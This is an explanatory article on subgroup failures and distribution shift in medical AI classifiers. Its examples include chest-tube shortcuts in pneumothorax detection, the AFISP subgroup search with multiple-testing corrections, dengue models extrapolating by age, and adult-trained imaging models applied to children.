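Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a model can also perform poorly on a subgroup because it is rare, its signs are subtle or its training labels are poor. A model for detecting hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of subtle ones and 91.1% of those in one uncommon location. These gaps were statistically significant but rest on few patients: the model missed about four of 38 subtle fractures, compared with about one if it had matched its overall rate. In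 another dataset, of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", the AUC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Only 60% of those cases were originally labelled abnormal. The researchers considered this gap unlikely to harm anyone, since degenerative disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

Researchers at a Munich hospital and the manufacturer Siemens Healthineers found the same weakness in images from Munich. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, tested several models on 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs. One model, trained only on public images, had an AUC of 0.767 for pneumothoraces with a chest tube and 0.601 for those without. About three quarters of the patients with a pneumothorax on one side had a tube, and weighting the two figures accordingly gives the overall AUC of 0.726. (The weighting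 works here because both comparisons used the same patients without a pneumothorax.)

The researchers trained their final model on images in which annotators had outlined the pneumothorax, so that the model could learn to locate it. Its AUC was 0.892 with a tube and 0.831 without. The gap shrank from about 17 points to 6, but the training images also came from more hospitals, so the outlines may not explain all of the improvement.

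In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022) tested CheXNet, a well-known chest X-ray model, on X-rays from the same Munich department to show how much the tube could affect a model's score. On all cases, its AUC ranged from 0.722 to 0.818, depending on the size of the pneumothorax. When they compared patients who had a pneumothorax but no tube with patients who had a tube but no pneumothorax, the AUC fell to between 0.483 and 0.593. If the score had depended only on the tube, this AUC would have been zero. A value near 0.5 suggests that the model recognized some signs of pneumothorax but gave the tube about as much weight.

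Some audits find smaller problems. Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, checked a commercial model that detects tubes and catheters on chest X-rays and judges whether they are in the right place. Several of the researchers worked for the company that makes the model. Its AUC was above 0.99 for detecting a device and between 0.86 and 0.91 for judging the device's position. The researchers calculated the position AUC only among patients who had the device, because the many X-rays without one are easy to get right and would have inflated the figure.

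Performance was similar for most types of device but weaker for PICCs, thin catheters that run from a vein in the arm towards the heart. The model missed 9 of 23 badly placed PICCs, and its AUC for detecting them was 0.79. Tang and colleagues suggest that PICCs are harder to see than thicker lines, and that the training images contained few PICCs with tips far from the heart.

Developers often begin an audit by grouping patients by age, sex or another recorded feature. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures don't always correspond to recorded features. For instance, a patient's file may not include the image's quality or the scanner's settings.

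Alternatively, software can group the images by similarity. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied a simple clustering method to the numbers a model computes internally for each image. Among the pneumothorax images, 17% of those in a cluster with many errors showed a drain, compared with 84% in a cluster with few errors. A person comparing the clusters might well have noticed the difference. On the limb X-rays, the method barely separated the known subgroups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a reason to expect such failures. Training encourages a network to ignore differences that don't help it assign labels, so the feature that marks a weak group may have had little effect on the numbers being clustered.

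### Underdiagnosis and the choice of threshold

Developers can also leave a weak group hidden by not reporting results for features they have recorded. This can hide serious errors such as underdiagnosis, in which a model labels a sick patient as healthy and may delay their care. The opinion article *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* (Tinco Aliaga, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that chest X-ray classifiers underdiagnosed patients from underserved populations more often than other patients. The rates were higher still among patients who belonged to several such groups.

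Reporting results by one feature at a time can miss poor results in groups defined by two features, such as older women. Suppose a classifier is right for 95% of younger women, 75% of older women, 75% of younger men and 95% of older men, and the four groups are of equal size. Its accuracy is then 85% for women, for men, for younger patients and for older patients. A report that broke the results down by sex and by age separately would show no difference.

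Comparing the AUC in each group can also miss underdiagnosis. If a model scores every woman, sick or healthy, ten points lower than a man in the same condition, it ranks women among themselves as well as it ranks men. But a larger share of sick women than of sick men will fall below a shared threshold. Tinco Aliaga and colleagues note more generally that physicians act at one threshold, while the AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds.

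*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* (Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the AUC and the errors at a particular threshold can diverge, even without dividing patients into groups. The study tested three general-purpose AI systems that accept both images and text, none of which is an approved medical device. The researchers assembled 1,500 X-rays for each of three conditions: an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs (pulmonary edema) and fluid around the lungs. Half the patients in each set had the condition, and half were women. Each system had to answer "present" or "absent" and state its confidence from 0 to 100.

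GPT-5.4 had the highest AUC for all three conditions, between 0.836 and 0.883. But it found only 29% of the enlarged hearts, 42% of the cases of fluid around the lungs and 4% of the cases of pulmonary edema. The table below shows the results for pulmonary edema, with the last two columns calculated from the sensitivity and specificity.

| System | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy if 50% have edema | Accuracy if 5% have edema |
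|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.836 | 4.3% | 99.7% | 52% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.761 | 87.6% | 46.1% | 67% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.745 | 97.3% | 24.1% | 61% | 28% |

GPT-5.4 missed about 718 of the 750 patients with edema. Its AUC was high because Haupt and colleagues calculated it from the model's stated confidence. An answer of "absent" with 60% confidence counted as a 40% probability of edema, and "absent" with 95% confidence counted as 5%. The model could therefore rank most patients with edema above most patients without it, even while answering "absent" for nearly everyone who had edema. A lower threshold might have caught many of the missed cases, but they did not test other thresholds.

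The last column shows that overall accuracy would be no safer to rely on. Where 5% of patients have edema, GPT-5.4 would be about as accurate overall as a rule that says nobody has edema. The patients with edema are themselves a small group with very poor results.

The exact figures may not hold in a hospital. The reference diagnoses came from radiology reports, and the researchers left out patients who had more than one of the three conditions, which made the task easier than it is in ordinary practice.

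### How AFISP searches for weak groups

A hospital may record dozens of features for each patient, which produces too many combinations for a person to check. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) describes AFISP, a method that automates much of the search. The researchers included staff of Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration.

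They tried the search on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate outside intensive care. They had built this model themselves, based on one already used at 19 hospitals, so the weaknesses they found may not exist in the original. The test data covered 60,998 adult stays at five Johns Hopkins hospitals.

1. The researchers chose 91 features that could define a group, including age, sex, more than 80 other medical conditions and how the patient came to be admitted.
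2. For a given fraction of the patients, such as a tenth, the software found the subset of that size with the worst expected performance, judging patients only by the chosen features. Repeating this for smaller and smaller fractions showed how quickly performance declined. The AUC was 0.986 for all patients and 0.919 for the worst 5%.
3. The researchers set a minimum acceptable AUC of 0.944, the performance of a simpler model. The worst tenth of the patients fell below it.
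4. A second program learned simple rules for telling patients in the worst tenth from the rest. Each rule combined up to three features, such as "has sepsis and anemia", and so described a group that a physician could recognize.
5. The software tested whether the AUC in each of these groups was really below 0.944, and kept the groups where the gap was both statistically significant and reasonably large.

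Thirteen groups remained. The lowest AUC was 0.81, among 562 patients with anemia and a nonspecific lung disease. The largest group was the 3,035 patients transferred from a nursing facility, about 5% of the total. Its AUC was 0.93. Nine of the 13 groups were defined by two or more features, so the researchers could not have found those exact groups by checking one feature at a time. The groups also overlapped heavily, with eight involving either nonspecific lung disease or acute respiratory failure.

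The gap between 0.81 and 0.986 probably exaggerates the model's weakness in the worst group. As the age example showed, easy comparisons between patients in different groups raise the AUC for all patients. Here, those comparisons may be between a very sick patient and one recovering from a minor operation. Ranking patients is harder for any model when all of them are seriously ill.

But the model could have done better with patients with anemia and lung disease. When the researchers added more of these patients to the training data, the AUC rose for both the group and the whole population. With 2,000 such patients, the group's AUC would match that of many of the other weak groups.

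Subbaswamy and colleagues compared AFISP with SliceFinder, a program that checks every combination of up to two features. SliceFinder examined 34,716 combinations and reported 748 weak groups, including all 13 that AFISP found. In a simulation with one planted weak group, SliceFinder found it about 95% of the time and AFISP about 83%. However, AFISP runs much faster when there are many features and produces a list short enough for someone to read.

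### How many of the weak groups are real?

Anyone who checks enough groups will find one that looks bad by chance. If a model performs equally well in 20 groups and the tests are independent, a researcher using the usual 5% standard for statistical significance has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. In a search through 34,716 combinations, the same standard would produce about 1,700 false alarms.

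Haupt and colleagues compared men and women on three measures, for three AI systems and three conditions, for 27 comparisons in all. They describe two clear differences, both in specificity, the share of patients without a condition whom the system correctly clears. Among patients without an enlarged heart, Gemini 2.5 Pro cleared 49% of men but only 41% of women. Among those without pulmonary edema, Claude Opus 4.5 cleared 50% of men and 42% of women. The researchers rightly advise caution. Even if the systems performed equally well for men and women, about one of the 27 comparisons would be expected to look significant by chance, and two would not be unusual.

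The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence when there are more tests. AFISP uses the Holm–Bonferroni method, which orders the results from the smallest p-value to the largest. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large if the group were not really worse. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next must be below 0.05 divided by that number minus one, and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5% or less.

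The drawback is that the test will often miss real but moderate weaknesses in small groups. With 34,716 combinations, the strongest result would need a p-value below about 0.0000014.

AFISP's other filter removes small gaps, because in a very large group even a difference that would hardly matter to a patient can be statistically significant.

Correcting for the number of tests doesn't fully solve the problem when researchers use the same data to find a group and to test it. If the true accuracy is 90% in each of 100 groups of 50 patients, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 78% by luck alone. Testing that group again on the same patients would give 78% again, but testing new patients from the group would give about 90%.

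AFISP tested its rules on the same data it used to derive them, and the correction covers only the rules that reached the final test. The evidence for one of the 13 groups also looks weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports a p-value below 0.0001 for every group, but for patients with a nonspecific lung disease and no infection, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC runs from 0.90 to 0.95, which includes the minimum of 0.944.

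The best check is therefore to define a suspected group in writing and then test it on patients who were not used to find it. The chest-drain finding has passed such a test, since Oakden-Rayner and colleagues noticed the pattern in an American collection and the Munich researchers found it again in their own patients. It also has a plausible explanation, because a drain is easy to see and usually accompanies a pneumothorax. Subbaswamy and colleagues had data from only one hospital network and could not check their 13 groups elsewhere, so those groups are better treated as leads to investigate.

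Even when a gap between groups is real, the feature that defines the groups may not cause it. Suppose a model misses 30% of breast cancers that distort the surrounding tissue and 10% of those that don't, whatever the patient's age. If 40% of the cancers in older women cause such distortion but only 10% of those in younger women do, the model will miss 18% of cancers in older women and 12% in younger women. It does worse on older women only because more of their cancers distort the tissue.

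*Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* reports an audit of mammography models in which distorted tissue raised the risk of a missed abnormality, even after the researchers allowed for age, race and breast density. Neither race nor density was significantly associated with missed abnormalities, though density did affect false alarms. For a physician, the appearance of the tissue may therefore be a better warning sign of a missed abnormality than the patient's race.

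Small samples can also hide poor results in a group. Tang and colleagues had only four badly placed feeding tubes of one narrow type. The model ranked all four correctly, giving an AUC of 1.00 and a reported confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.00. The researchers calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing new samples from the same cases, which contained no ranking errors, so every new sample also gave an AUC of 1.00. Four tubes are too few to show that the model is perfect.

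Measuring a classifier's accuracy in one group to within five percentage points takes about 250 patients from that group if the accuracy is around 80%. If the group makes up 2% of all patients, a random test set would need about 12,500 people to include that many. Collecting extra patients from the group and reporting their results separately is usually more practical. Homeyer and colleagues recommend evaluating each relevant subset on its own, with enough cases for a meaningful result.

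Like multicalibration, AFISP cannot help a group that is missing from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that if a model performs very badly on patients with HIV but the test data contain few or none of them, the search will not discover the problem.

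## What happens when patients differ from the training population

A classifier trained on children's X-rays will still label an adult's X-ray, and the label won't show that the patient differs from the training population. Its reliability depends on how adults differ from the children in the training data and whether the model uses the features that differ. Researchers distinguish several kinds of difference because a remedy for one may not work for another.

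### Three kinds of shift

Let X stand for what the classifier receives, such as an image or a set of blood results, and Y for the diagnosis. P(X, Y) describes how often each combination of findings and diagnosis occurs in the training population. Q(X, Y) describes the same thing for the patients the classifier meets in use. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* defines a shift as any difference between the two. It helps to split the joint distribution into parts, which can be done in two ways:

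P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

P(Y | X) is the probability of the diagnosis given the findings, and P(X | Y) is the probability of the findings given the diagnosis. Each kind of shift changes one part and leaves another unchanged.

In covariate shift, the mix of findings changes but their meaning does not:

P(X) ≠ Q(X), but P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X)

A model that uses age and blood counts might move from a clinic for children of all ages to one that sees mostly teenagers. If patients of the same age with the same blood counts have the same risk of disease in both clinics, this change is called covariate shift. Lu, Li and Evans (2025), in *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, point out that predictions should then carry over without correction. This holds only where the model has learned the relationship between findings and risk correctly, and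 a model trained only on patients up to 15 has no data from which to learn it for a 60-year-old. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* recommends dropping the requirement of equal risk from the definition, because the relationship often changes along with the mix of patients, for instance when an unmeasured factor affects both the findings and the outcome.

In label shift, the disease becomes more or less common but looks the same in those who have it:

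P(Y) ≠ Q(Y), but P(X | Y) = Q(X | Y)

*Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) illustrates label shift with an outbreak of dengue, a viral infection spread by mosquitoes. The share of feverish patients who have dengue rises, but the symptoms of dengue stay the same. Patients' ages can also change this share. In a Vietnamese study of feverish children, those with dengue had a median age of 9 and the others a median age of 5, so a larger share of feverish patients would have dengue at a clinic for older children. If dengue affects the blood in the same way at every age, a classifier that uses only blood counts would face label shift there.

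The third kind is a change in what the findings mean:

P(Y | X) ≠ Q(Y | X)

When this happens over time, it is often called concept drift. *Evaluation of the Diagnostic Utility of the Traditional and Revised WHO Dengue Case Definitions* gives an example involving age. The traditional definition relies partly on symptoms such as headache and joint pain, which children under four cannot report reliably, so the researchers left those symptoms out for that group. The definition then had a sensitivity of 37.1% and a specificity of 95.3% in children under four, compared with 91.4% and 39.4% in older children. Where one feverish child in five has dengue, a child under four who meets the definition has a 66% chance of having it, compared with 27% for an older child.

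Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether the disease causes the findings or the findings cause the label. Melanoma affects how a skin lesion looks, and a biopsy establishes whether melanoma is present. Melanoma can become more common without looking any different, so label shift is plausible. But if the label is a doctor's verdict on the picture, such as "suspicious", the picture causes the label. The mix of pictures can then change while doctors keep judging them by the same standards, which is covariate shift. Moving from children to adults may fit neither pattern, because both how common a disease is and how it looks can differ between them.

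### Age as a shortcut

Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on an incidental feature, as with the chest drains and the Covid images. Shortcut learning makes a model vulnerable to shifts that would otherwise be harmless, though it is not itself another kind of shift.

A classifier can use age as a shortcut even if age is not one of its inputs. *Predicting pediatric age from chest X-rays using deep learning* reports that a network estimated children's ages from their X-rays with an average error of just under six months, and a little over seven months on external images. A pneumonia classifier could therefore pick up age from the image. If the sick children in its training data were mostly older than the healthy ones, it could treat looking older as evidence of pneumonia. Testing on a random split of the same data would not reveal the problem. An adult looks older than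 any of the children, so the classifier could count an adult's age as evidence of pneumonia whether or not the adult has it.

It is hard to tell from the outside whether an image classifier does this. A model that takes age as an ordinary input is easier to examine because its developers can publish the weight it gives each year of age.

### How a model extends what it learned about age

Tuan, Nhan and colleagues (2015), in *Sensitivity and Specificity of a Novel Classifier for the Early Diagnosis*, developed the Early Dengue Classifier from the records of 5,707 Vietnamese children aged 1 to 15. It is a logistic regression model, which adds up weighted inputs to obtain the logarithm of the odds of disease. (The odds are the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it.) Taking logarithms of the published odds ratios gives approximately:

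ln(odds of dengue) = constant + 0.140 × age − 0.248 × white cells − 0.062 × platelets

Age is in years, white cells in thousands per cubic millimetre and platelets in tens of thousands. Each extra year of age multiplies the odds by about 1.15 (e^0.140). This described the children in the study reasonably well.

The formula has no upper limit on age. A 60-year-old is 45 years older than the oldest children, so the model puts their odds at 1.15⁴⁵, or about 540, times those of a 15-year-old with the same blood counts. A decision tree instead sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient is older than eight, and gives the same prediction to everyone who ends up on the same branch. A tree built on these children can't learn an age cutoff above 15 because it has no data from older patients, so it gives a 60-year-old the same prediction as a 15-year-old with the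 same blood counts. The table shows what happens if both models give the 15-year-old a 10% risk.

| Age, with the same blood counts | Logistic model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10% | 10% |
| 30 | 47% | 10% |
| 45 | 88% | 10% |
| 60 | 98% | 10% |

Tuan and colleagues flagged any child with a predicted risk of at least 33.3%. At that threshold, the logistic model would flag a 60-year-old with the same blood counts as a 15-year-old whose predicted risk is 0.1%. The 60-year-old's white cell count would have to be about 25,000 per cubic millimetre higher to offset the 45-year age difference. The median white cell count among the children without dengue was 8,900.

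The tree may also be wrong about the 60-year-old. Its predictions don't change with age past its last age cutoff, but the true risk may. Unlike the logistic model, though, it can't predict a risk outside the range found in children, which limits its error. Tuan and colleagues never proposed using their classifier on adults, and the calculation is not a criticism of its use in children.

### Five populations with dengue

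Lu and colleagues tested how well such a model transfers. They found five public datasets from earlier dengue studies, including the one from Vietnam, and fitted a separate logistic model to each. All the models used age, white blood cell count and platelet count as predictors. The Thai dataset had blood results from two points in the illness, and they treated these as separate training sets.

| Country | Ages | Patients | Share with dengue | AUC within the same dataset |
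|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 1–15 | 5,726 | 29.7% | 0.83 |
| Indonesia | 1–98 | 1,486 | 31.4% | 0.89 |
| Philippines | 1–85 | 1,573 | 16.3% | 0.85 |
| Thailand | 6 months–15 | 257 | 60.7% | 0.82 and 0.86 |
| Malaysia | adults | 368 | 45.4% | 0.74 |

The last column shows AUCs from cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly fit the model to part of a dataset and test it on the rest. These AUCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.89. Three ordinary measurements were evidently enough to rank patients fairly well in five countries, provided the model was trained on patients from the same study.

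The researchers then applied each model to the other datasets. Most AUCs fell only slightly. The clear exceptions came from models trained on the Vietnamese or Thai children and tested in Indonesia or the Philippines, where the patients included adults. The lowest AUC was 0.547, little better than chance, for a model trained on the earlier Thai blood results and tested on the Indonesian patients.

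The Thai dataset's small size may have made matters worse, but the model based on more than 5,000 Vietnamese children also performed substantially worse on the mixed-age populations. The age slope is a likely explanation. With a slope like the one Tuan and colleagues found, a 40-year-old would have 66 times the predicted odds of a 10-year-old with the same blood counts, so the model would rank most adults above most children. Many of those rankings will be wrong unless the patients with dengue are much older than the rest. These errors would lower the pooled AUC, although comparisons between age groups can also inflate it, as an earlier example showed.

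Lu and colleagues checked this by removing everyone aged 16 or over from the Indonesian and Philippine test sets when the model was trained on children. For the model trained on Malaysian adults, they kept only the older patients. The AUC rose in every case and was above 0.75 for all pairs of datasets with similar age ranges. Once ages matched, the model could therefore rank patients reasonably well across countries with different rates of dengue.

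Removing adults from the test does not improve the model for adults. A physician in an adult clinic would need to know how the child-trained models performed among adults alone, but the study did not report this.

Adding more predictors did not help. When Lu and colleagues trained a model with 11 predictors on the Vietnamese children and tested it in the Philippines or Malaysia, the AUC fell below 0.5, which is worse than chance. One of the added predictors was body weight, so the model would have had to extrapolate a second slope far beyond the children's range, but the researchers did not test whether weight caused the drop.

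The researchers also tried decision trees and support vector machines. Logistic regression suffered most from differences in age range, but elsewhere it usually achieved a higher AUC than the trees. A developer who chose the model with the best AUC on children could easily end up with the one that handles adults worst.

### Correcting for prevalence

Even where the models ranked patients well, their probabilities were often wrong, because the share of patients with dengue ranged from 16% to 61%. Under label shift, Bayes' rule provides a correction. If p is the predicted probability, π₁ the prevalence in the training data and π₂ the prevalence where the model is used, then:

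corrected p = (π₂/π₁) p / [(π₂/π₁) p + ((1 − π₂)/(1 − π₁)) (1 − p)]

Suppose a model trained on the Thai children, 60.7% of whom had dengue, estimates a patient's risk of the disease at 60%. In the Philippine dataset, the prevalence was 16.3%.

1. The disease term is (0.163 / 0.607) × 0.60 = 0.161.
2. The no-disease term is (0.837 / 0.393) × 0.40 = 0.852.
3. The corrected risk is 0.161 / (0.161 + 0.852) = 0.159, or about 16%.

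The result makes sense because 60% was almost exactly the average risk in the Thai data, so the findings gave very little information about this patient, and the average risk in the Philippines was about 16%. The same rule changed a 70% probability to 28% in the earlier breast imaging example.

Lu and colleagues applied the correction after matching the age ranges where they could. It improved the fit of the predicted probabilities in 20 of the 28 pairs of training and test sets. They used the true prevalence in each test set, which a clinic may not know, especially for a seasonal infection. They also tried three ways of estimating prevalence from the model's output, but none was consistently reliable. One sometimes gave a prevalence below 0% or above 100%. Averaging the uncorrected predictions had the smallest typical error but could still be badly wrong.

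The correction can't fix an age mismatch. It multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, about 0.13 in the Thai example. This changes the probabilities but not the order of the patients, so the AUC stays at 0.547.

Correcting for prevalence also assumes that patients with dengue have the same findings in both populations. Age is one of those findings, and its distribution differs between Indonesian dengue patients, who were up to 98 years old, and Thai dengue patients, who were up to 15. In the earlier example of a 15-year-old and a 60-year-old with identical blood counts, correcting the Vietnamese model for the Philippine prevalence would lower the child's risk from 10% to about 5%, but the older patient's only from 98% to about 96%. The older patient's risk stays high because the correction doesn't change the age slope that produced the 98%.

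A clinic could correct the predictions for adults separately, using the prevalence among adults. This might bring their average predicted risk closer to the true average, but the model would still predict a much higher risk of dengue for a 60-year-old than for a 30-year-old with the same blood counts.

### Seizures in children and adults

An earlier study of a different kind of data found that models trained on children performed worse on adults, and vice versa. Saab, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Weak supervision as an efficient approach for automated seizure detection in electroencephalography*, trained neural networks to recognize the start of a seizure in recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They had recordings from 5,076 patients at a children's hospital and 7,363 at an adult hospital, both at Stanford. Some models examined 12-second clips and others 60-second clips. A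 specialist checked the test clips.

| | 12-second clips | 60-second clips |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, trained and tested on children | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| AUC, trained and tested on adults | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Loss when a child-trained model met adults | 26 points | 7 points |
| Loss when an adult-trained model met children | 4 points | 14 points |

Saab and colleagues do not state the baseline for each loss, which is given here in points of 0.01 AUC. Their graphs compare the two models on the same test clips, which suggests that the child-trained model reached an AUC of about 0.56 on adults with 12-second clips. If they instead measured the loss from its result on children, the AUC would be about 0.65. Either is poor for a model that scored 0.91 on children. Each test set contained only about 250 clips, so the 4-point loss may be due to chance, but the 26-point loss is unlikely to be.

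12-second clips were also difficult for the adult models, and the researchers suggest several reasons. Adults more often have seizures that begin in one part of the brain and develop slowly, while children more often have generalized seizures, which are easier to recognize in a short clip. Head size also differs, and different people may have labelled the recordings at the two hospitals. The difference in seizure types could also explain the 26-point loss. If a model has learned to detect children's seizures from a few seconds of recording, a clip of an adult's seizure that has barely begun to develop may contain little information it can use, and a full minute would contain more.

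Differences between hospitals had effects of a similar size. Saab and colleagues compared their 60-second Stanford model with one trained on a smaller public collection from Temple University Hospital. Each model did worse than the local one on the other hospital's recordings, the Stanford model by 4 points and the Temple model by 24. The children and adults in the main experiment also came from different hospitals, so age may not explain all of the loss there.

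### A model trained on both children and adults

Training a model on both children and adults avoids having to extrapolate to ages missing from the training data. Perez de Souza, Keating and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Predicting Rare Outcomes*, tried this to predict in-hospital deaths among 911 children and 4,011 adults who came to a Tanzanian hospital with injuries. They had previously tested a score called PRESTO on children there. Few of the children had died, so they hoped that adding adults would improve the score.

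The researchers divided the combined data into training and test sets with the same proportions of children and adults in each. The study therefore doesn't test whether a classifier trained on one age group works on the other, although they reported the results separately by age.

| | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the three best models | 0.79–0.84 | 0.71–0.74 |
| Sensitivity | 75–81% | 62–64% |
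| Positive predictive value | 19–24% | 7–8% |

The models did better on children than on adults, even though children made up less than a fifth of the patients. The paper's abstract reports the reverse, with AUCs 0.05 to 0.08 lower in children, and gives a different number of adults from the main text. The abstract is probably wrong, because the detailed results and the discussion both report better performance on children. About 15 of the 220 children in the test set died, too few to be confident about the size of the difference.

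The models included interaction terms, which multiply age by heart rate, blood pressure and breathing rate, and these may have helped. The children had a median heart rate of 104 beats a minute and the adults 85, so a rate that is ordinary in a small child can be a warning sign in an adult. Interaction terms allow a model to weigh a heart rate of 110 differently at age 4 than at age 40, which it could not learn to do from one age group alone.

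Adding the adults' data improved predictions for the children little or not at all. PRESTO had an AUC of 0.81 in the same team's earlier test on Tanzanian children, which is within the range of the new results. Perez de Souza and colleagues suggest that the many adults with mild injuries diluted the information about the few children who died.

*The role of age in the relationship between brain structure and cognition*, a study of brain scans, found a more regular pattern with much smaller differences. It compared models that predicted cognitive performance from 1,439 brain measurements. The correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.095 for models trained on the same age group, 0.090 for those trained on all ages and 0.085 for those trained on a different age group. All three correlations are very weak and none concerns a disease, so their order matters more than their size.

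### Adult-trained models and children's images

None of these studies took a chest X-ray classifier trained on children, like the one from Guangzhou, and tested it on adults. Research on medical images has mostly tested adult-trained classifiers on children, since developers have far more images of adults. Hua, Heller and colleagues (2025) found in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* that children made up less than 1% of the patients in public imaging datasets that recorded enough information about age.

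Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, reviewed 20 studies that applied unadapted adult-trained models to children. All but two reported worse performance. Several studies reused the same patients, so the 20 studies cover only 16 separate groups. Many also took their adult figures from a manufacturer or an earlier paper instead of testing adults, so the exact size of any loss is uncertain.

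The largest losses were in finding nodules, or small lumps, on lung CT scans. One study compared two programs at a setting that allowed two false alarms per scan in adults. FlyerScan found 83.9% of adults' nodules and 68.4% of children's, while MONAI found 95.5% of adults' nodules but only 53.1% of children's. A hospital that chose between them by their adult results would have picked the one that found fewer nodules in children.

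The children's nodules were about half as wide on average (5.4 versus 11.0 millimetres). In a separate study, a commercial program found only 39% of the nodules in patients aged 12 to 18. When the researchers excluded nodules smaller than the program was meant to detect, the figure rose to 68%. Nodule size therefore explains part of the low detection rate, and the program might also miss small nodules in adults.

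Two studies in the review concern pneumonia in children. One tested an adult-trained network on 5,856 X-rays, almost certainly the Guangzhou collection, since that study's training and test images add up to exactly the same number. The network's AUC was 0.95 on adults and 0.82 on these children. The other study reported an AUC of 0.74 and an accuracy of 76.5% for a model trained mostly on adults. The model's sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value imply that about 73% of the images showed pneumonia, so labelling every image as pneumonia would have been nearly as accurate.

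Models trained on children's images have reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on the data used in that second study. Comparing them with an adult-trained model exaggerates the effect of age, because their training images came from the same source as the test images. For an adult-trained model, both the hospital and the age group were new.

The decline was largest in the youngest patients. Commercial software for adult chest X-rays labelled 87.5% of children's images correctly, and 81.5% of its mistakes were in children aged two or younger. When researchers left out those children and ignored one condition, an enlarged heart, accuracy rose to 96.9%, close to the 97–99% that the manufacturer reported for adults. A later study of the same patients found AUCs of at least 0.973 for four conditions. But in the youngest children, the software detected only half the cases of pneumothorax at the threshold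 set for adults, and 60% at a lower threshold.

The same pattern appears in segmentation, the task of outlining an organ in an image. The Dice score measures how well a program's outline matches an expert's, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. One lung segmentation model developed for adults scored 0.37 in children under two, 0.83 in those aged 2 to 11, and 0.94 in those aged 11 to 18. Its best score in adults was 0.95.

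### False alarms about the size of the heart

In a preprint, Hua and colleagues examined the problem with enlarged hearts in more detail. They trained the same kind of neural network on each of four large collections of chest X-rays, one from Vietnam, one from Spain and two from the United States. Nearly all the patients were adults, and the few children included almost no infants. The researchers chose each network's threshold using images from its own collection. They then tested all four networks on healthy children aged 10 or younger from a Vietnamese hospital and on healthy adults.

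Since all the people tested were healthy, every report of an enlarged heart was a false alarm. Among adults, the rate of false alarms had no consistent relationship with age. Among children, it rose as age fell, with a correlation of −0.928 between age and the false-alarm rate after the researchers put the four networks on a common scale. (This correlation describes rates in groups of children, so it does not mean that age almost determines the result for an individual child.)

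Differences in equipment or country do not easily explain the pattern, because it appeared whichever collection the network was trained on, including the Vietnamese one. The researchers adjusted the brightness and contrast of the children's images to resemble the adults', but the youngest children still had high rates of false alarms. A likelier explanation is that the heart normally takes up a larger share of the chest in an infant than in an adult, so a proportion that suggests disease in an adult can be normal in a baby.

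The experiment does not measure how many children with enlarged hearts the networks would have found. Raising the threshold for young children would reduce the false alarms, but measuring how many cases this would miss requires images of children with the condition.

Software for detecting spine fractures in children has had a similar problem. A growing child's vertebrae can be slightly wedge-shaped, and software made for adults can't easily distinguish this shape from a mild fracture. In one study that Laborie and colleagues reviewed, such a program detected only 46% of mild fractures.

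### When transfer worked

A difference in age does not always matter. AI-Thyroid, a program trained on adults to distinguish cancerous from benign thyroid nodules on ultrasound, had AUCs of 0.913 to 0.929 in two groups of children, compared with 0.922 to 0.938 in earlier studies of adults. The groups came from South Korea and the United States, and 41% of nodules were cancerous in one group and 18% in the other. A second thyroid program had about the same sensitivity in children as in adults, but its specificity was 36% in children and 52% in adults. AI-Thyroid's results therefore don't show that other thyroid ultrasound programs trained on adults will work as well in children.

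The other study without a loss tested a program that outlines organs in the head and neck before radiotherapy. Its outlines were about as good for children as for adults. But when patients lay face down or were rotated, the Dice score for some organs fell to between 0 and 0.1, in adults as well as children, so a physician who checked only the patient's age would have missed the problem.

In the dengue study, the age range of the training patients mattered more than their average age. Models trained on the Indonesian or Philippine patients, who included both children and adults, had AUCs above 0.75 on the Vietnamese and Thai children. Because their training data included children, these models did not have to extrapolate the effect of age. Lu and colleagues conclude that training data should cover at least the age range of the patients the model will be used on.

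In an apparent exception among their own results, the model trained on Malaysian adults also predicted well for the Vietnamese and Thai children, although its training data included no children. This may be because the age slope didn't have to be extended as far. Going from adults to children extended it downwards by about 15 years at most, whereas going from the Thai children to the oldest Indonesian patient extended it upwards by more than 80. The Malaysian model may also have had a gentler slope, which would produce smaller errors over any age gap.

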